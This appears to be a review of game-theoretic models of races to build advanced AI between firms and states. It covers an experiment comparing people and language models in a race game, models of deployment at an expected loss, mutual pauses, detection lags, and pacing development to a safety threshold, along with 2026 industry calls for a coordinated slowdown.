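| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
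| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 came closest to switching sharply from unsafe to safe play. It was almost always unsafe at 10% and almost never at 90%, and its average unsafe rate of 33% implies that it was mostly safe at 60% too. At each level, it usually made the choice that has the higher payoff when both players make it. That is a sensible rule for a player facing a copy of itself, but these results don't show that the model worked it out.

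GPT-5.4-nano acted unsafely about as often as people did, but the rival's last move predicted its choices much less well. When Pham and colleagues sorted the action sequences into eleven common patterns, people produced all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and looked up the payoff for a single round without error, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. A model that makes valid moves therefore may not understand the race. However, they did not run this test on the seven models they compared with people, most of which are more capable, so it provides little evidence about what those models understood.

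Changing the description of the game, but not the game itself, also affected behaviour. When the researchers told Qwen a different story about the race and replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, its rate of unsafe play shifted by up to 34 percentage points. The story made a difference only when P, rather than Q, stood for safe.

Telling a model what sort of executive it was had an even larger effect. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured willingness to take risks was almost unrelated to how they played.

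In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, while GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe 84% to 87% of the time. Neither showed the steady rise with group size that one might expect from Han and colleagues' formula. The trials were small, with ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size. The payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players.

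### From the game to companies

The results for people contradict the assumption that the strategy with the higher payoff takes over, which gives the evolutionary model its sharp thresholds. To fit the human data, the researchers had to reduce β from 2 to 0.01 and make random switching more common. At β = 2, a developer is almost certain to copy a strategy whose payoff is 50 higher. At β = 0.01, the probability is 62%, not much higher than the 50% expected by chance.

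This objection applies more to the model's forecast of how people play their first race than to its account of what happens after many races. Each participant played once and never saw how other pairs had done, so nobody could copy participants who had done well. AI companies can watch each other for years, but a race for lasting supremacy may happen only once, which would also leave little time for copying to work.

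The experiment cannot show that competition makes people less safe, because it did not include people who developed alone or competed for a smaller prize. The players also knew the exact odds of a setback, could not talk to each other and had a few pounds at stake, whereas companies have boards, staff, customers and regulators, and argue about the odds. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, similarly criticizes the theory for mostly assuming that the winner takes everything and leaving out the social setting in which developers work.

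The largest difference is that a reckless winner in the experiment ruined only itself. Participants therefore had no reason to slow down, or to persuade a rival to slow down, to protect themselves from the rival's mistakes. Companies would have reason to do both in a race where one company's disaster would ruin them all.

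## Races between states: the gap, the enmity and the speed of learning to be safe

Three models of AI races between states all include a disaster that hits everyone, but they reach different conclusions about whether rival states will hold back. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that states will deploy the technology even at an expected loss. Roussel and colleagues find that a pause can be in each state's own interest. Stafford and colleagues find that states may deploy or pause, depending on their enmity and how far apart they are in the race. Since the models share the assumption of a common disaster, the disagreement must come from some other assumption.

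### Deploying at an expected loss

In Tan's model, either of two states can deploy AGI at any time, and the first to do so pays a cost I and ends the race. With probability π the AGI is safe, and it is then worth V to the state that deployed it and nothing to the other. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each state D. Waiting makes success more likely because safety research continues. After t years,

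π = 1 − e^(−λt),

where λ is the rate at which states learn to make AGI safe.

A state that deploys first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I. If its rival deploys first, it expects −(1 − π)D. The expected cost of disaster is the same in both cases and cancels, so going first is better than coming second whenever

V > I/π.

Deploying brings an expected gain, however, only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". A state in this region expects to lose by deploying, but to lose more if its rival deploys. Suppose V is 100, I is 10, D is 200 and π is 0.5. Deploying first is then worth −60 and coming second is worth −100, and the region runs from V = 20 to V = 220. Doubling D raises the upper limit to 420 and leaves the lower limit at 20. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive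 war makes a first strike less attractive.

Faster learning lowers the risk of disaster if something else delays deployment, but not if states deploy as soon as going first beats coming second. (The calculations in the rest of this part follow from Tan's formulas but are not Tan's.) If V stays at 100, going first beats coming second once π passes 10%, and deploying brings an expected gain once π passes 70%. With λ at 0.5 a year, states reach these points after about 2.5 months and 2.4 years. Doubling λ halves both times, which shortens the dangerous period between them. But states that deploy at the first point just do so earlier, still with a 90% chance of disaster. If nobody can deploy for a year, π reaches 39% with λ at 0.5 and 78% with λ at 1.5, which is above the 70% needed for an expected gain.

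The share of the loss that each state bears can matter more. If one state would lose 50 from any disaster and the other 200, each still does better by going first, because its own loss is the same whoever deploys. The state that would lose 50 would expect to gain 15 by deploying even if its rival never would. The result changes if a disaster does more harm to the state that causes it. In the example, a state has no reason to rush if a disaster caused by its rival would do it less than 60% as much harm as one it caused itself. If its rival's disaster would do it no harm, the region disappears.

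Tan suggests creating such a difference with a deposit that a state forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be 2D to make states as careful as is best for both together, and Tan accepts that nobody could pay that much. States could also share the prize. In the example, promising the loser 40% is enough to remove the advantage of going first.

A state's confidence in its own safety work has the opposite effect. If it thinks its AGI is 50% likely to succeed and its rival's 40%, it would deploy to stop the rival even if AGI were worth nothing. The more it fears disaster, the stronger its reason to deploy becomes.

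### Can both states wait?

Tan assumes that the rival is already speeding towards deployment. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models an earlier decision, when both states can still choose between normal and accelerated development. It finds that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived downsides of accelerating outweigh the advantage of being first.

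Tan's example changes similarly if both states can wait and get 0 by doing so. The table assumes that if both deploy, each has an even chance of being first.

| Cost of disaster, D | Deploy alone | Both deploy | Only the rival deploys | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | −10 | −30 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 100 | −10 | −30 | −50 | Stag hunt: wait if the rival is at least 67% likely to wait |
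| 200 | −60 | −80 | −100 | Stag hunt: wait if at least 25% likely |
| 400 | −160 | −180 | −200 | Stag hunt: wait if at least 11% likely |

The suicide region is thus a stag hunt in which the states cannot choose to wait together. If they could, a larger D would change their behaviour, because they would need less trust to hold back. Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that makes states more afraid of a larger one, would not slow the race, but it might if both states could wait.

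*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, starts from this possibility. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes. Winning is as good as losing is bad, and whoever builds it has a probability p of causing a disaster that ruins both. If disaster is d times as bad as winning is good, building alone is worse than mutual restraint when

p > 1/(1 + d).

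The threshold is 10% at d = 9 and 1% at d = 99. Apart from the cost I, this is the same condition that puts a state in Tan's suicide region. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

The essay responds to a post by Hunter Ash, who wrote that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%. Ash argued that a state that secretly builds a safe superintelligence wins at once, and the loser has no way to retaliate. But in a stag hunt, a state doesn't need the threat of retaliation to stop it from building, because building when its rival doesn't would make it worse off. Ash's figure of 50% is right only if a state would lose no more from disaster than it would gain from winning.

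Secrecy still matters, because states need trust to reach the better equilibrium. The threshold for p does not depend on how bad losing would be, as the essay points out, but the amount of trust required does. At d = 9 and p = 20%, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do so. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, this would rise to 62%. The two sides may also disagree about p. At d = 9, a state that puts p at 5% would build whatever its rival did, so one optimistic state is enough to start a race.

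A more serious difficulty is that a pause has to end. Suppose that both of Tan's states wait until safety research makes success 90% likely and then deploy together. In the example with D at 200, each would expect 20. A state that moved slightly earlier would be sure of going first and expect about 60, so its rival would want to move earlier still. The same reasoning applies to every earlier date, back to the point where success is only 10% likely. As in the patent races where a tiny lead decides everything, what the states expect at the end determines what they do at the start. Roussel and colleagues expect something similar in a version of their model with many moves, where they think states would pause until further safety gains were worth less than getting ahead of the rival.

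This argument holds only if states can deploy at very short notice. If each could deploy on only one day a year, with λ at 0.5, both could wait three years, until success was 78% likely. Deploying a year early would lower the chance of success to 63%, and the added danger would outweigh the advantage of being first. They could not wait for a fourth year. An agreement to share the prize equally would also solve the problem, since neither state would then gain by going first. A treaty that stops development without settling how the prize will be shared afterwards is therefore more fragile than the essay suggests.

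### When holding back alone makes the world safer

In both Tan's model and the essay, a state that holds back while its rival builds gives up its chance to win without reducing the danger, because the rival's system is just as likely to cause a disaster either way.

Much depends on the essay's assumption that the first superintelligence can stop any later one from doing harm. Suppose instead that if both states build, each system has an independent chance p of causing a disaster, even if it comes second. At d = 9, the game would still be a stag hunt for p between 10% and 11%, but above 11% a state would do better to hold back regardless of what its rival did.

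Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, likens the race to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each would rather swerve than crash. The comparison fits only if a state would rather lose than race against a rival that is sure to race. In the essay's game a state would never rather lose, because joining the race adds no danger.

In the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses alone does reduce the danger, because it might still win. Pausing in this model means developing with full precautions rather than stopping, and one of the two states always ends up with superintelligence. A racing state gains 0.15 points of capability over a paused one. If it wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a paused winner has none. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C, where W is the winner's advantage.

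In the main case, W is 1 and luck matters enough that a state 0.2 points ahead wins 88% of the time if both do the same. The formulas then give the smallest C at which each state would pause:

| | Evenly matched | One state 0.2 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, if its rival pauses | 1.6 | Any cost |
| Leader, even if its rival races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Laggard, if its rival pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Laggard, even if its rival races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

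Two evenly matched states both race if catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each would pause even without trusting the other.

With a gap of 0.2, the stag hunt disappears. Both states race when C is below 1.4. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which gives the laggard a 38% chance of winning. Above 3.6, both pause, and the leader doesn't need to trust the laggard because it would pause even if the laggard raced. A mutual pause therefore requires a higher C when one state has a clear lead, but it is also more stable.

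If luck matters half as much, the chance that a paused state beats an equally capable racing one falls from 18% to 5%. The cost at which an evenly matched state would pause alone rises from 8.9 to 53, while the cost at which both could pause together rises only from 1.6 to 2.2. As luck disappears, pausing alone becomes almost pointless, as in Tan's model, but a mutual pause remains possible. So whether states seem bound to race depends mainly on what the modeller thinks a state achieves by holding back, either by making the outcome safer directly or by leading its rival to hold back too.

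### Testing the 15% risk

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. But these researchers were estimating the danger from advanced AI in general, while the figure in the model should be the danger from racing compared with a pause that removes all of it.

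The table varies the figure for two evenly matched states. In the original model, a state that takes more risk also gains more speed, so the middle columns change both risk and speed. The last two columns keep the speed advantage at 0.15 and change only the risk.

| Risk from racing | C for a mutual pause | C for pausing alone | C for a mutual pause, speed fixed | C for pausing alone, speed fixed |
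|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 32.1 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 | 0.3 | 3.1 |

A higher risk always makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. Its effect on pausing alone depends on whether the extra risk also brings faster development. If it does, a state that pauses alone is less likely to beat its rival, so it needs a stronger reason to pause. A mutual pause can still be in both states' interest under all of these changes, although at a 5% risk this may require catastrophe to be nearly seven times as bad as winning is good.

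The result also holds if a pause leaves some danger. If the winner poses a 5% risk after pausing and a 15% risk after racing, the cost needed for a mutual pause rises from 1.6 to 2.7. If pausing removed no danger, it would never be worthwhile.

Roussel and colleagues do not estimate C. They argue that states increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing open letters, polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary by KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, they say that whether the conditions for a pause hold today is a separate question. Growing fear of disaster does not settle it, because C is measured against the value of winning, and leaders may be raising their estimates of that value too. In September 2026, CBS News reported in *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that President Xi had warned of a "loss of control"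 of AI, while China's government rejected calls to slow down. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI and wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### Learning, and the temptation to use what one has learned

Stafford and colleagues model two states that can wait, learn and reconsider. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level after each period. In every period it can wait, deploy the most capable version of the technology it can build or, from the second level, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state at the top level can deploy safely and is certain to succeed. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and disaster −1, where e is enmity and is always below 1. A state may therefore have good reason to wait, but it risks losing while it does.

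They find that making the most capable version safer can make the whole race more dangerous. In one example, enmity is 0.3, the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, and one state starts a level ahead. The overall risks below come from solving their model with these inputs.

| Danger of the most capable version | What the states do | Overall risk of disaster |
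|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and use the weaker version if the laggard catches up | 4% |
| 18.5% | The leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits; both use the most capable version if tied | 9% |
| 16% | Both use the most capable version from the start | 17% |

Cutting the danger of the most capable version from 22% to 16% would more than quadruple the overall risk, because states that had been too afraid to use it would start to. Further safety improvements would then reduce the risk. But even if this version became as safe as the weaker one, the overall risk would be about 5%, slightly higher than before states started using it.

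This offsetting is stronger than in the budget models, where firms usually offset only part of a safety improvement. A small improvement can lead a state to deploy instead of waiting, and its rival may then follow. When enmity is higher, states already use dangerous versions, so safety improvements are more likely to reduce the overall risk.

Enmity also determines whether a gap between the states is dangerous. With the 22% figure above, the overall risk is 4% if one state is ahead and 9% if they are tied, because a laggard with low enmity prefers to wait. A laggard with high enmity may deploy instead. Suppose enmity is 0.9 and each time the laggard deploys, it has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. The leader can use a weaker version with a 13% chance of winning and a 1% chance of disaster. The laggard still deploys, because losing would be almost as bad for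 it as a disaster. If knowledge grows by a level in only 1% of periods, the overall risk is about 41% with a gap and 7% with a tie. If enmity falls to 0.4, the laggard waits and the risk is about 7% in both cases.

In the 2013 model with public capabilities, a team that catches up puts more pressure on the leader but becomes no better at making its own AI safe. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that catches up also learns to achieve the same performance with less danger. Whether a close race is safer therefore depends partly on whether developers learn to control their AI as they make it more capable.

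Stafford and colleagues report that both findings hold in versions of the model where a disaster harms only the state that caused it, where no level of knowledge is perfectly safe, or where more than two states compete. They always use the safest equilibrium, so the danger could be higher than these figures if real states fail to coordinate.

They caution against trying to manage the gap by helping one side. Lowering enmity is a more reliable aim, since in their model it never raises the overall risk. They also suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety advance until it is large enough to make a powerful technology much safer, or work on a less powerful version that states might use instead. For example, major military powers have so far held back from deploying fully autonomous robotic weapons, partly for fear that they would kill civilians or escalate a crisis by mistake.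 A modest improvement in reliability could persuade them to deploy such weapons while much of that danger remained.

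## When developers learn late that a rival has stopped

If one developer stops and its rival carries on, the danger remains and the rival pulls ahead. A developer may therefore be willing to stop only if its rival would soon find out and stop too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh work out how quickly the rival has to find out.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the later part of the race is a stag hunt, because a firm that knew its rival had stopped would want to stop too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) instead treats this problem as a prisoner's dilemma.

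The two firms start at the same level and advance at the same constant speed until each stops for good. Only further development is dangerous, so once both have stopped, each keeps earning at the level it has reached.

### How far firms go when they see each other stop

Suppose a firm's rival has already stopped. If the firm continues for a moment, it raises its future profits by some percentage but risks losing them all. It should continue as long as the percentage increase is larger than the probability of loss. This profit growth is the price of safety in the model, because the firm gives it up by stopping. The discount rate doesn't affect the decision, since the firm earns profits while it develops.

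This rule gives an upper and a lower bound on how far the more advanced firm goes when each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped. The upper bound is the level at which two tied firms would each find the next step not worth its risk if the other stopped. A firm that reaches this level stops, because it knows that its rival will immediately do the same and that its stopping will therefore end the danger. The lower bound is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. A more advanced rival makes the next step more valuable in percentage terms, so a firm left alone in the race goes at least that far. The two firms cannot plan to stop together before the upper bound, because each would gain by continuing a little after the other had stopped.

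In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm at level x with a rival at level y earns a profit proportional to

e^(0.3x) × e^(γx) / (e^(γx) + e^(γy)).

The first factor is a prize that grows with the firm's own technology. The rest is the firm's share of the market, and γ measures how strongly a lead raises that share. With γ at 1, the next step is worth 0.8 per unit of technology to a firm tied with its rival (0.3 from the prize and 0.5 from the share). The hazard at level t is 0.2e^(kt), where k is the hazard's growth rate. Setting this equal to 0.8 gives an upper bound on t of ln(4)/k.

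The table shows the two bounds and the chance of disaster by the time the more advanced firm reaches each one. Fudenberg and Koh do not report these chances, which follow from their formulas.

| Hazard growth, k | Lower bound | Upper bound | Disaster by lower bound | Disaster by upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.9 | 6.9 | 54% | 95% |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 44% | 78% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 34% | 53% |

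When the hazard grows faster, firms stop so much sooner that the overall risk falls. A higher starting hazard has a similar effect: doubling it to 0.4, with k at 0.4, lowers the upper bound to 1.7 and the risk at that bound to 63%. The worst case is a constant hazard below 0.8. There is then no upper bound, and two firms that are level with each other never reach a point where both would stop. If the constant hazard is above 0.8, they stop at once.

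Rivalry raises the upper bound. If γ is 0, each firm gets half the market whatever it does, and the two bounds coincide at 1.0, where the risk is 22%. When γ is 1 and k is 0.4, both firms go to the upper bound of 3.5 in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute. When γ is above about 1.8, one firm stops early and the other goes further, but not as far as the upper bound. The firm that stops early accepts a smaller market share because its rival also stops sooner when facing a less advanced competitor.

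The effect of faster progress depends on what happens to the danger. If both firms advance twice as fast and each step is as risky as before, they stop at the same level in half the time, with the same overall risk. If the hazard per month at each level stays the same instead, each step carries half the risk. The upper bound then rises from 3.5 to 5.2, and the chance of disaster by that point rises from 78% to 83%. (These figures also follow from the formulas.)

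### Danger that outlasts development

The upper bound depends heavily on the assumption that stopping ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a hazard that stays at its highest level after both firms have stopped. In that case, stopping only keeps the danger from growing, so a firm compares its percentage gain with the growth of the hazard divided by the sum of the hazard and the discount rate.

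In the market example with k at 0.4, that ratio cannot exceed 0.4, while the gain to a firm that is level with its rival is always 0.8, so the upper bound disappears. A higher hazard also prolongs the race in this version, because firms that already face a high risk of losing everything have less to protect.

In another variation, the hazard depends on how many firms are still developing. The upper bound then depends on the danger from one firm alone. If each of two active firms causes half the hazard in the original example, the bound rises from 3.5 to 5.2. A firm that stops makes further development safer for its rival, and Fudenberg and Koh suspect this could encourage the rival to continue.

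### When news of a stop arrives late

Now suppose that each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random lag. The news arrives at a rate ω per unit of time, so the average detection lag is 1/ω. The news is always accurate, but a firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still developing or has already stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh study this in a simpler example, in which a firm's profit grows at a rate α while it develops and shrinks at a rate β while its rival does. The hazard, λ, is constant and higher than α, so a firm that learns its rival has stopped will stop immediately. This represents a race that has already reached the upper bound. With a discount rate of r, each unit of current profit has the following value to a firm:

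- 1/r if both firms stop now
- 1/(r + λ − α + β) if both race forever
- 1/(r + λ + β) if the firm stops and its rival never finds out
- (1 + ω/r)/(r + λ + β + ω) if the firm stops and its rival stops on hearing the news

Racing forever is an equilibrium if the second value is at least as large as the last, which means that neither firm gains by stopping first. The two are equal when

ω = rα/(λ − α + β).

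In the main case, r is 0.1, λ is 1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25. The threshold is then 1/15, or an average lag of 15 units of time. (These inputs break a condition that Fudenberg and Koh state, that r should exceed α − β, but the formula does not need it.)

A lag of 15 is very long in this example, since at a hazard of 1 disaster strikes after one unit of time on average. The news therefore has only a 1 in 16 chance of arriving first, but even that chance makes stopping worthwhile because a safe future is worth 10 and racing forever only 1.18. If the hazard were 0.6, the threshold detection rate would rise to 1/7, and the chance of the news arriving before disaster would have to be 19%. If the hazard stayed at 1 but the discount rate were 0.5, the threshold would be 1/3. Firms need faster detection when the technology is less dangerous or when they care less about the future.

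When detection is slower than the threshold, racing forever is one equilibrium. Another is for both firms to stop at once, since neither would want to carry on alone. When detection is faster, both firms stop at some finite date in every equilibrium.

But the firms may not stop soon enough. Each would rather its rival stopped first, because it can keep improving until it learns that the rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this waiting game is short when detection is very fast. In the main case, their proof applies only to detection rates above about 18, which is 275 times the threshold for ruling out an endless race. At a rate of 100, the average delay is at most 0.18 units of time, so the risk from delay is at most about 16%. At rates between 1/15 and 18, their results guarantee that the firms would eventually stop, but not that they would stop before a disaster. A delay of five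 units would carry a 99% risk.

### When the rival might never stop

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival would stop on hearing the news. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm may be of a type that never stops. Trust here is the probability that the rival is willing to stop, not the probability that it keeps its promises.

Firms can cooperate either by stopping together on a known date or by one stopping first and hoping that the other follows. These approaches require different amounts of trust.

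At a detection rate of 0.5, a firm learns that its rival has stopped after an average lag of two units. If the firms have a date for stopping together, each is therefore tempted to keep going until it hears that the other has stopped. If the rival is willing to stop, stopping on the date is worth 10, compared with 5.45 for waiting for confirmation. If the rival never stops, stopping on the date is worth 0.74, compared with 1.18 for racing on. Stopping on the date is the better choice if the firm thinks there is at least an 8.7% chance that its rival is willing.

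Stopping first requires more trust. If a willing rival would otherwise race on, a firm that stops first gets 3.24 instead of 1.18. If the rival never stops, the firm again gets 0.74 instead of 1.18. Stopping first is worthwhile only when trust is above 17.4%.

These two figures divide trust into three zones:

- Below 8.7%, both firms race forever in every equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- Between 8.7% and 17.4%, willing firms may stop together at once, but racing forever is also an equilibrium.
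- Above 17.4%, two willing firms cannot both be certain to race forever. The chance that they do is at most the square of the ratio between the odds needed for stopping first and the actual odds. At 50% trust, this limit is about 4%.

In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark read the paper as showing that avoiding disaster depends on firms' ability to trust each other. But in this example they need little trust, because racing is so dangerous that even a small chance of a safe future is worth a lot.

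Faster detection makes the requirement for stopping first easier to meet, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it makes the requirement for stopping together harder to meet, because waiting for confirmation becomes less dangerous and firms are more tempted to break the agreement. The table shows the results when the odds that a rival is willing to stop are 0.09, which corresponds to a trust of 8.3%.

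| Detection rate | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Result at 8.3% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.3% | 25.9% | Stop together or race forever |
| 0.5 | 8.7% | 17.4% | Race forever |
| 1 | 12.2% | 11.1% | Race forever |
| 2 | 18.5% | 7.9% | One firm may stop first |

Stopping together is no longer an equilibrium once the detection rate rises above about 0.43, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only at about 1.79. Between those rates, better monitoring rules out one way of cooperating before it makes the other possible. Someone who improves monitoring may therefore also need to change the plan, from setting a common stopping date to persuading one firm to stop first.

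This double effect of transparency occurs only in a narrow range of trust. In the main case the range is from 6.9% to 11.7%. With less trust than that, firms cannot stop together at any detection rate. With more, stopping first becomes worthwhile before stopping together ceases to be possible, so faster detection never brings back a situation in which every equilibrium is an endless race. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, the range moves to between 34% and 42%. It is still narrow, but the trust involved is less extreme. (Fudenberg and Koh do not calculate these ranges.)

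The effect on overall risk may also be small. If trust is 8.3% and each firm really is that likely to be willing to stop, both are willing in only 0.7% of cases. In all other cases at least one firm never stops, and disaster is certain whatever the detection rate. Losing the chance to stop together matters much more if firms are willing to stop but wrongly doubt each other.

The cooperation that returns at high detection rates is also fragile. At a detection rate of 2 and a trust level of 8.3%, the upper limit on the chance that two willing firms race forever is 90%. Even with instant detection, the limit is 30%. More trust lowers these limits much faster than more monitoring does.

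### Why seeing actions can help when knowing capabilities hurts

In the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing rivals' capabilities often made the race more dangerous, but a team could not respond to what its rival did.

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can cause its rival to stop. If the rival will never find out, the first firm gives up its position and the danger continues. The sooner the rival learns, the less time the first firm spends falling behind and the more likely both are to stop before a disaster. The useful information is that a firm has stopped, not how capable it is, because both firms advance at the same known speed until one of them stops.

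Monitoring can also be used to detect cheating instead of restraint. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), two governments each choose whether to pause or secretly advance during a single review period. Without monitoring, this game is a prisoner's dilemma. In the late-stage example from *Racing to Ruin*, two firms that fully trust each other can stop together no matter how slow detection is. The results differ because the governments would gain from an unanswered advance, while the firms would find one too dangerous.

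Slow detection weakens cooperation in both settings. *Agreements Have a Clock* leaves out discounting and the chance of a disaster before inspectors report, and notes that including them would make a late finding harm a cheating government less. The governments would then need more monitoring to deter cheating. Each government's gains from cooperation limit how much it will pay for that monitoring.

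### What permanent stopping rules out

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, so it cannot pause briefly to see whether its rival follows. This makes stopping first riskier than a short trial pause would be. It also makes news of a stop unusually valuable, because the rival knows the stop is permanent. A real inspector could confirm that a company's chips were idle today, but not that they would stay idle.

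Because stopping is permanent, a firm that has kept an agreement to stop also cannot threaten to resume racing if its rival breaks the agreement. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if firms could restart, such threats could keep them well below the upper bound but could also sustain races beyond it, since the argument for the bound relies on firms being unable to restart.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can resume development after stopping. They show that two firms whose capabilities are level with each other and with safety can keep development to the pace of safety by threatening a permanent race if either departs from it. The threat works only if both firms prefer that pace to a race, and it is weaker when firms can hide their most capable models before release.

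## When safety improves at a steady rate and developers choose their speed

In the slowdown that AI companies discussed in 2026, developers would continue their work, but only as fast as safety work allows. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask whether two firms that care only about profit would keep to that pace without a government forcing them to.

### The calls to slow down

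Earlier in 2026, Anthropic asked AI companies, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,386 signatures by September. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the employees asked the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown, not to begin one. Fortune (2026) called the letter's wording careful and slightly vague.

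In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Days later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments. He used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe, not halting development. Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026) reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him, and that Altman promised evaluators similar access at OpenAI. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reported that coordination between companies may need an exemption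 from antitrust law.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. One of his principles would let the authorities block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026). Representative Greg Casar replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

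### A moving safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) at every moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, so a racing firm gains one unit of capability per unit of time. The safety threshold, the highest capability that is currently safe, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. A firm is pacing when it stays on the threshold by moving at speed g.

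The danger depends only on the more advanced firm. There is no risk while its capability is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, disaster occurs at a hazard rate λ, which may grow with how far capability exceeds the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

A firm's profit grows at a rate α for each unit of its own capability and shrinks at a rate β for each unit of its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2 and β = 1 in their examples, so when both firms race, each firm's profit grows 2.7-fold per unit of time. Firms discount the future at a rate r, which is 3 in those examples.

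Fudenberg and Koh look mainly for Markov perfect equilibria. In these, a firm's speed depends only on the current position (both firms' capabilities and the threshold), not on how the firms got there. Neither firm would gain by changing its strategy at any position, even one the firms never expect to reach.

### When firms race and when they pace

Suppose that both firms are on the threshold and that the hazard above it is constant. If both race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but they face the hazard λ. Both therefore prefer racing if

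λ < (1 − g)(α − β).

Nothing can then keep the firms at the threshold. A firm that races does at least as well as it would if both raced, whatever its rival does, because a slower rival raises the firm's profits without changing the danger.

Now suppose that one firm is slightly ahead, on the threshold, and its rival always races. If the leader also races, its profit grows faster by (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress is the same either way. Racing is the leader's best choice only if

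λ ≤ (1 − g)α.

Above this cutoff, a leader would pace for a while to avoid the danger even if it expected no cooperation, so racing from every position cannot be an equilibrium.

The table applies the two cutoffs to a constant hazard of 0.3, with α = 2, β = 1 and r = 3. The values are per unit of current profit. Pacing together is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), and racing together is worth 1/(r − α + β + λ).

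| Safety speed, g | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Only racing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.455 | 0.435 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.476 | 0.435 | Only pacing |

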